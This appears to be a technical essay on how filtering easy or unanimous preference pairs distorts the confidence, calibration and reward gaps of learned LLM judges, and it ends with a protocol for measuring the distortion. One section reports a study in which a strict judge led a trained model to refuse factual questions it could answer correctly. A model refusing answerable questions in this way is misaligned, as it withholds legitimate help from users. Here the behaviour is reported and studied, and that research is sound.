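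Rawls treated the most confident judgments as provisional fixed points that a moral theory has to accommodate, whereas a filter that drops easy cases removes such judgments from the training data. If a theory implies that slavery is acceptable, most people will reject the theory and keep the judgment. They then use principles that pass such tests to judge cases where they are unsure. A judge trained on clear pairs and then applied to close ones would follow a roughly similar order.

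Rawls was concerned with how confident a person is after careful thought, which differs from how many annotators agree after a quick look. His fixed points are also provisional, so a person may give one up if it conflicts with enough other judgments and principles. Training has no equivalent step, because it fits the judge to whatever labels are in the data.

Some philosophers reject the filter even in ethics. They argue that hesitant judgments can contain useful evidence, and that discarding them makes it harder to correct views that people hold with misplaced confidence. People in many societies have been confident about moral views that their descendants rejected. Rawls's method therefore gives a stronger reason to keep clear cases than to discard the rest.

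### What pretraining may already supply

A learned judge, however, usually begins as a language model trained on an enormous amount of text, including many statements that people should avoid harm, tell the truth and answer the question. If the model has already absorbed these shared values, preference data may only need to teach it finer distinctions, much as a law student who knows that theft is illegal can concentrate on difficult cases.

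The reply is strongest for majority labels. Suppose the judge in the calculation already has the correct weights of 5 and 1 from pretraining. On average, the majority labels of the remaining harm pairs push the harm weight up and down equally, so it stays at 5.

Individual votes, by contrast, push the weight up by a total of 1.3 and down by about 100 on the 100 or so surviving harm pairs, using the same measure of pull as in the three-annotator calculation. Training on these votes would therefore steadily erase what the judge had learned about harm. A short training run, or a penalty for moving far from the starting model, would limit this effect.

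Some evidence suggests that pretrained models miss preferences that people find clear. On the 291 strong preferences in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a language-model judge with no training on participants' choices was right 59.6% of the time, and a group of existing reward models averaged 58.8%. Both could see the stored information about the user. A model trained on other participants' strong preferences reached 72.8%. The untrained judge and the reward models chose the personalised answer much more often than people did. These preferences concern the use of personal information, however, and a model might do far better on widely shared values such as avoiding harm.

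Pretraining can also leave gaps in the most basic judgments. Language-model judges can accept answers with no content, such as a single colon. Adding plainly empty answers to the training data as negative examples largely fixed the problem, although that experiment did not test filtering out easy cases.

Most fully trained R3 judges got slightly worse at chat comparisons, which suggests that training on hard cases may also weaken judgments the starting model already makes well. Pretraining may therefore give a judge most of what it needs for those judgments, but the judge may not keep it.

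### Agreement that comes from shared error

Annotators can agree unanimously and still be wrong. For example, five annotators may all prefer an answer that contains a dangerous dose of a medicine because its explanation is confident and none of them checks the dose. A filter based on agreement would class that pair of answers as easy.

The risk is greater when AI judges provide the votes, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this with ten judges, made by giving each of five small open models two different prompts. On 1,133 pairs from a RewardBench test set, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21. They converted this into an equivalent number of independent judges with the formula

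$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar{\rho}}$$

where $n$ is the number of judges and $\bar{\rho}$ is the average correlation. If the errors were independent, the result would be 10. With the measured correlation, it is 3.5, and Hossain and colleagues apply the same figure to unanimous votes. They caution that it summarises lost information and does not mean that three or four judges could replace the ten.

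Stronger judges made fewer errors, but their errors overlapped more. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each got 91% to 93% of 400 RewardBench pairs right. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. On 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, they averaged 71% and their majority vote was right 68% of the time, so combining judges from three companies did not improve accuracy on safety questions, where shared values matter most.

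Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the reference labels. If a label is wrong and three good judges all choose the better answer, the calculation counts three errors. Hossain and colleagues found that reversing up to 10% of the labels at random barely changed the correlation among the ten small judges. But when judges are right more than 90% of the time, a few wrong labels could account for a larger share of their errors.

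Adding different kinds of judge helped more than adding similar ones. On RewardBench, the errors of the frontier models and the small open models had a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five open judges to six frontier ones doubled the equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. Agreement across a mixed group is better evidence that a pair is truly easy than agreement among similar judges. These figures describe AI judges, and human annotators may share more or fewer errors.

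Errors that annotators share can distort a judge's weights as much as an agreement filter does. In the harm-and-style calculation, suppose annotators miss the harm in one harm pair in ten, and 99.3% of them choose the more harmful answer in those pairs. A judge that cannot tell these pairs from the others, trained on all the individual votes, would learn to weight harm 2.1 times as heavily as style. Dropping the unanimous pairs does not fix this, because the filter removes correct and mistaken agreement at the same rate. The ratio falls further, to 1.7. To correct the labels, someone would have to check a sample of the unanimous pairs more carefully than the original annotators did.

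## When the judge's use makes the skew matter, and how to measure it

The same distortion can be harmless or serious, depending on how a developer uses the judge's scores. A system that returns the best of several drafts needs the scores in the right order. A system that accepts or rejects single answers also needs a given score to mean the same thing every time. A system that uses the scores to train another model needs them far enough apart for that model to learn from.

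### Picking the best of several answers

If a system uses the judge only to pick the highest-scoring of several answers to one prompt, the calculated loss of confidence from training without unanimous pairs would do no harm, as long as the judge still ranks the answers in the same order.

Close candidates are the hardest to rank correctly. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. Its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 across all answers, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt, because much of the overall agreement came from differences between prompts. Choosing answers by the judge's scores captured 21% of the improvement that a perfect choice would bring over a random one.

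Part of the problem was that the judge used only about 20 different scores, so two-thirds of the pairs were tied. When Landesberg asked the same judge to compare two answers directly, ties fell from 60% to 4% of 7,000 pairs, and the captured improvement rose from 21% to 61%. Accuracy ranged from 66% on pairs with close reference scores to 94% on pairs with scores far apart.

These results favour training on close pairs, but easy comparisons still matter, because overrating a single bad draft can make the judge pick wrongly. Suppose one of 16 drafts is good, and the judge has a 2% chance of scoring each of the other 15 above it. If the errors are independent, the judge will pick a bad draft 26% of the time.

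### Screening answers against a threshold

A screening judge mostly sees ordinary cases. Suppose 90% of its cases are easy, and it is wrong on 1% of the easy cases and 30% of the hard ones, for an overall error rate of 3.9%. If training on hard cases lowers the error rate on hard cases to 20% but raises it on easy cases to 3%, the overall error rate rises to 4.7%.

A threshold also requires scores that are comparable across prompts. The Bradley-Terry loss does not ensure this, because it depends only on the differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt.

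A judge can rank answers almost perfectly and still be bad at deciding which to accept. *When the Right Answer Is Missing* (2026) tested Jev, a model that returns probabilities without writing any text, on menus of candidate answers to arithmetic questions. Jev scored 0.985 at separating correct from incorrect candidates, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Yet at the default threshold of 50%, it classified every candidate correctly on only 88 of 200 menus, and it accepted more than one candidate on 55. Judges that write out a rating are also unreliable. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had language models rate the same answer ten times, and at least one rating in five differed from the most frequent one.

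An agreement filter can make a threshold useless. In the three-annotator calculation, a judge trained on the individual votes of the surviving pairs never assigns a probability above 67%. If a developer accepts an answer only when the judge assigns at least a 90% probability that it beats a standard reply, no answer will pass. A 60% threshold would fail less visibly, because it would accept only answers that at least 80% of annotators prefer.

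A judge calibrated on one mix of cases can also be miscalibrated on another. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, calibrated a judge on 1,024 labelled answers to maths problems and then used its probabilities to train a small model. The judge's calibration error was 7.4% on the model's answers to a broad set of problems. On problems that the model mostly failed, the judge's average probability was 28%, but only 17% of the answers were correct.

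### Training another model

A policy trained by reinforcement learning has little to learn from if the scores of its answers barely differ. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that this slows training however accurately the judge ranks the answers. They measure the separation by the reward variance, which is half the average squared gap between two answers drawn at random from the policy:

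$$\text{Var}(r) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[(r_A - r_B)^2\right]$$

The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to $\text{Var}(r)^{-1/3}$, so an eightfold cut in the variance doubles this minimum. When the variance is low, the gradient is small and changes slowly, so training cannot quickly speed up.

To test this, Razin and colleagues treated an existing reward model's scores as the truth. They made one judge that ranked answers perfectly but compressed their scores to a variance of 0.11. Five ordinary reward models had variances of 0.31 to 0.63 but correctly ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own answers. The perfectly accurate judge improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate judges did. After one pass through the data, improvement in the true score correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on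 the policy's own answers.

Those correlations come from only six judges, one of which was built to be accurate but slow. Accuracy also mattered more in longer runs, where the true reward under imperfect judges levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. The result is consistent with Lin and colleagues' finding that wide-gap judges trained better policies without ranking pairs more accurately.

Razin and colleagues put all the judges on a common scale before comparing them, so a filter that shrank every gap by the same factor would not slow training in their setup. But the filter in the three-annotator calculation shrinks wide gaps more than narrow ones, so rescaling would still leave obviously bad answers too close to good ones. This matters most early in training, when the policy still writes many bad answers.

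As the policy improves, the judge increasingly has to choose between good answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, calculated how much each part of the judge's range counts. Let $u$ be an answer's rank among the starting model's answers, from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest, and let the scores be spread evenly. Training multiplies the answer's probability by a factor proportional to

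$$e^{u/\beta}$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. With $\beta = 1$, the trained model gives 15% of its probability to the top tenth of answers and 38% to the bottom half. With $\beta = 0.1$, the figures are 63% and 0.7%, so errors among the best answers matter far more than errors among the worst.

The experiments used written rubrics, which a language model refined by comparing pairs of answers. On general prompts, the trained policy's win rate against a stronger model was 33.5% when the rubrics came from comparing one pair of good answers, 36.8% with one pair of excellent answers, and 39.7% with four varied pairs of excellent answers. These results support comparing answers that are close in quality and near the top of the range. An agreement filter is a crude way to select such pairs because it also keeps pairs of equally bad answers.

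### What a trained model inherits from its judge

A judge's low confidence on one kind of question can carry over to the model it trains. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained two models to answer short factual questions or reply "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an answer the judge accepted, 0 for one it rejected, and 0.5 for "I don't know". Most of the judges were small language models that estimated the probability that an answer was correct without seeing the reference answer.

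A lenient judge rewards many wrong answers, so developers may raise its threshold. But a stricter judge also withholds the reward from more right answers. The table shows this when Qwen3.5-9B is the judge used to train Llama 3.1 8B. The last column covers questions outside the training data that Llama had answered correctly before training.

| Judge's threshold | Answers accepted | Wrong answers rewarded | Right answers rejected | Known capitals of former states refused |
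|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50.0% | 80% | 49% | 13% | 0% |
| 79.8% | 64% | 18% | 26% | 42% |
| 94.0% | 49% | 6% | 42% | 88% |
| 98.2% | 37% | 2% | 56% | 98% |

The judge's strictness alone explains most of its rejections of correct answers. About 83% of the untrained model's answers were correct, so any judge that accepts only 37% of all the answers must reject more than half of the correct ones.

The last column shows the effect of where those rejections fell. The judge gave slightly lower probabilities to the capitals of states that no longer exist. For example, it gave "Rome" a 96% chance of being the capital of the Roman Republic, which was below the strictest threshold. Llama correctly named 12 such capitals in the 750 training questions, and the judge rejected 11 of them at that threshold. Llama then refused nearly all the former-state capitals it could name, but still answered almost all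 the present-day ones. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right capital for 94% of those it had refused.

To confirm the cause, the researchers copied the judge's verdicts at the 79.8% threshold and changed only the 12 on former-state capitals. Llama refused 5% of questions about unseen capitals when all 12 verdicts were acceptances and 90% when all were rejections. Overall accuracy and refusal rates did not reveal the loss. By contrast, the better-informed judges' knowledge of individual answers corrected only about one answer in a hundred on new questions.

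Yue and Vance did not train any judges on filtered data, so the link to easy cases is an inference. A filter that removes most examples of a clear-cut category may leave the judge slightly unsure about it, and a strict threshold could turn that doubt into a general refusal. It is also uncertain whether this happens with longer answers.

### Filters that arise from routing

Developers can filter out easy cases without meaning to. Strong judges are slow and expensive, so some systems send them only the cases that a cheaper judge is unsure about. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested this with cheap judges such as Jev and with Claude Opus 5.5 as the strong judge. On the LLMBar test set, sending 17% of the cases to Opus gave 91.7% accuracy, the same as sending all of them.

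Routing uncertain cases to a strong judge or to human reviewers leaves the cheap judge unchanged. The skew appears if the developer then retrains the cheap judge on the labels they produce. If 17% of 10,000 cases are escalated, the new training set contains those 1,700 cases and omits the 8,300 on which the cheap judge was confident. If 3% of those confident verdicts were wrong, about 250 errors would also go uncorrected.

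This filter is milder than dropping unanimous pairs because it selects cases before anyone gives them new labels, but the retrained judge still has to extrapolate to easy cases.

The skew also depends on how the system measures uncertainty. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) send pairs to a strong judge when they lie far from the reward model's training data. The strong judge can therefore receive an obvious case of an unfamiliar kind while the reward model keeps a familiar near-tie. They did not retrain on the strong judge's labels, but doing so would skew the training data towards unfamiliar cases more than close ones.

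*COACT* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that keeps easy pairs in the training data. In each round, a policy writes eight answers to every problem. The answer that agrees most with the others is labeled preferred, and the one that agrees least is labeled rejected. A stronger model with access to the correct solutions checks 300 pairs. These include the pairs with the least agreement and some high-agreement pairs whose problems least resemble those already verified. The other high-agreement pairs enter the training data with their agreement-based labels.

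The check on easy-looking pairs was useful because 83% to 87% of the pairs it selected in the last round had the wrong label. Keeping the remaining easy pairs raised accuracy from 36.4% to 41.2% on school maths, but only from 12.0% to 12.1% on competition maths. The larger training set could explain some of this gain.

*COACT* therefore keeps the easy pairs, but it does not restore the natural mix. It drops uncertain pairs that exceed the checking budget, and any unchecked pairs with a shared error keep the wrong label. It also trains a policy on problems that have correct answers, so it provides no direct evidence about a judge's confidence. A simpler safeguard for a judge is to also escalate a random 5% of the confident cases, which would add 415 labels in the example above, and to give those cases more weight in retraining.

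### Raters who see only hard cases

People who label the escalated cases may shift their standards because they rarely see clear cases. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed students 1,000 dots ranging from purple to blue and asked whether each was blue. For some students, the share of dots in the blue half of the range gradually fell from 50% to 6%. These students began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue, while the other students' judgments stayed the same.

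In later versions of the experiment, the shift persisted when Levari and colleagues warned participants that blue dots would become rarer, and when they offered money for consistency. The shift reversed when they made blue dots more common. Participants who judged research proposals also rejected more of the ambiguous ones after clearly unethical ones became rare.

Reviewers of AI answers might similarly start to reject borderline answers if they rarely see clearly harmful ones, and a judge retrained on their labels would learn the stricter standard. But routing also removes clearly harmless answers, which could offset the shift. The risk is probably smaller for preference pairs, because a change in standards affects both answers. Reviewers could instead become more lenient. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) point out that in most research on visual search, people miss more targets when targets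 are rare. A developer can check for drift by giving reviewers the same set of cases at intervals.

### A test for the skew

A developer can measure the effect of a filter directly:

1. Draw a random test set from the cases the judge meets in use, and set it aside before filtering anything. Collect at least four votes on each case.
2. Apply the filter to the training pool, then draw a random sample of the same size from the unfiltered pool.
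3. Train the same base model on each set with the same settings, and repeat with several random seeds.
4. Run all the judges on the test set, and report accuracy, calibration and average reward gap at each level of annotator agreement.

The fourth vote prevents a misleading measure of calibration on pairs where the first three votes agree. Suppose 90% of annotators prefer answer A in every pair, and the judge correctly reports 90%. Three annotators will all choose A in about 73% of the pairs. If the developer measures calibration on those pairs using the same three votes, every vote is for A and the judge looks 10 points underconfident. A separate fourth vote is for A 90% of the time, which shows that the judge is well calibrated.

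If the breakdown shows lower confidence and smaller reward gaps on unanimous pairs but no loss of accuracy, recalibration may be enough. If accuracy falls too, some of the easy pairs probably need to go back into the training data.

Each use also needs its own check. When the judge picks the best draft, the check is the share of the possible improvement that its picks achieve. When it screens answers, the checks are the rates of wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers at the threshold actually used. When it is used for training, the checks are the reward variance on the policy's own answers and the refusals for each kind of question.

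Small losses of accuracy take many cases to detect. If each judge has its own random test set, the number of cases needed per judge for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from $p_1$ to $p_2$, at the usual 5% significance level, is about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

Detecting a fall from 97% to 95% takes about 1,500 cases per judge. Running both judges on the same cases usually takes fewer, because only the cases where one is right and the other wrong affect the comparison. If the filtered judge gets 3% of the cases wrong that the other gets right, and the reverse happens on 1%, about 780 cases are enough. Even if the reverse never happens and the filtered judge only loses 2%, the test needs about 390 cases, more than the 358 comparisons in RewardBench's Chat section.

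These numbers apply to each level of agreement separately. If half of the ordinary cases are unanimous, a test set needs about 1,560 cases to include 780 unanimous ones. Detecting the predicted fall in average confidence, from 90% to 63%, should take only about a hundred cases.
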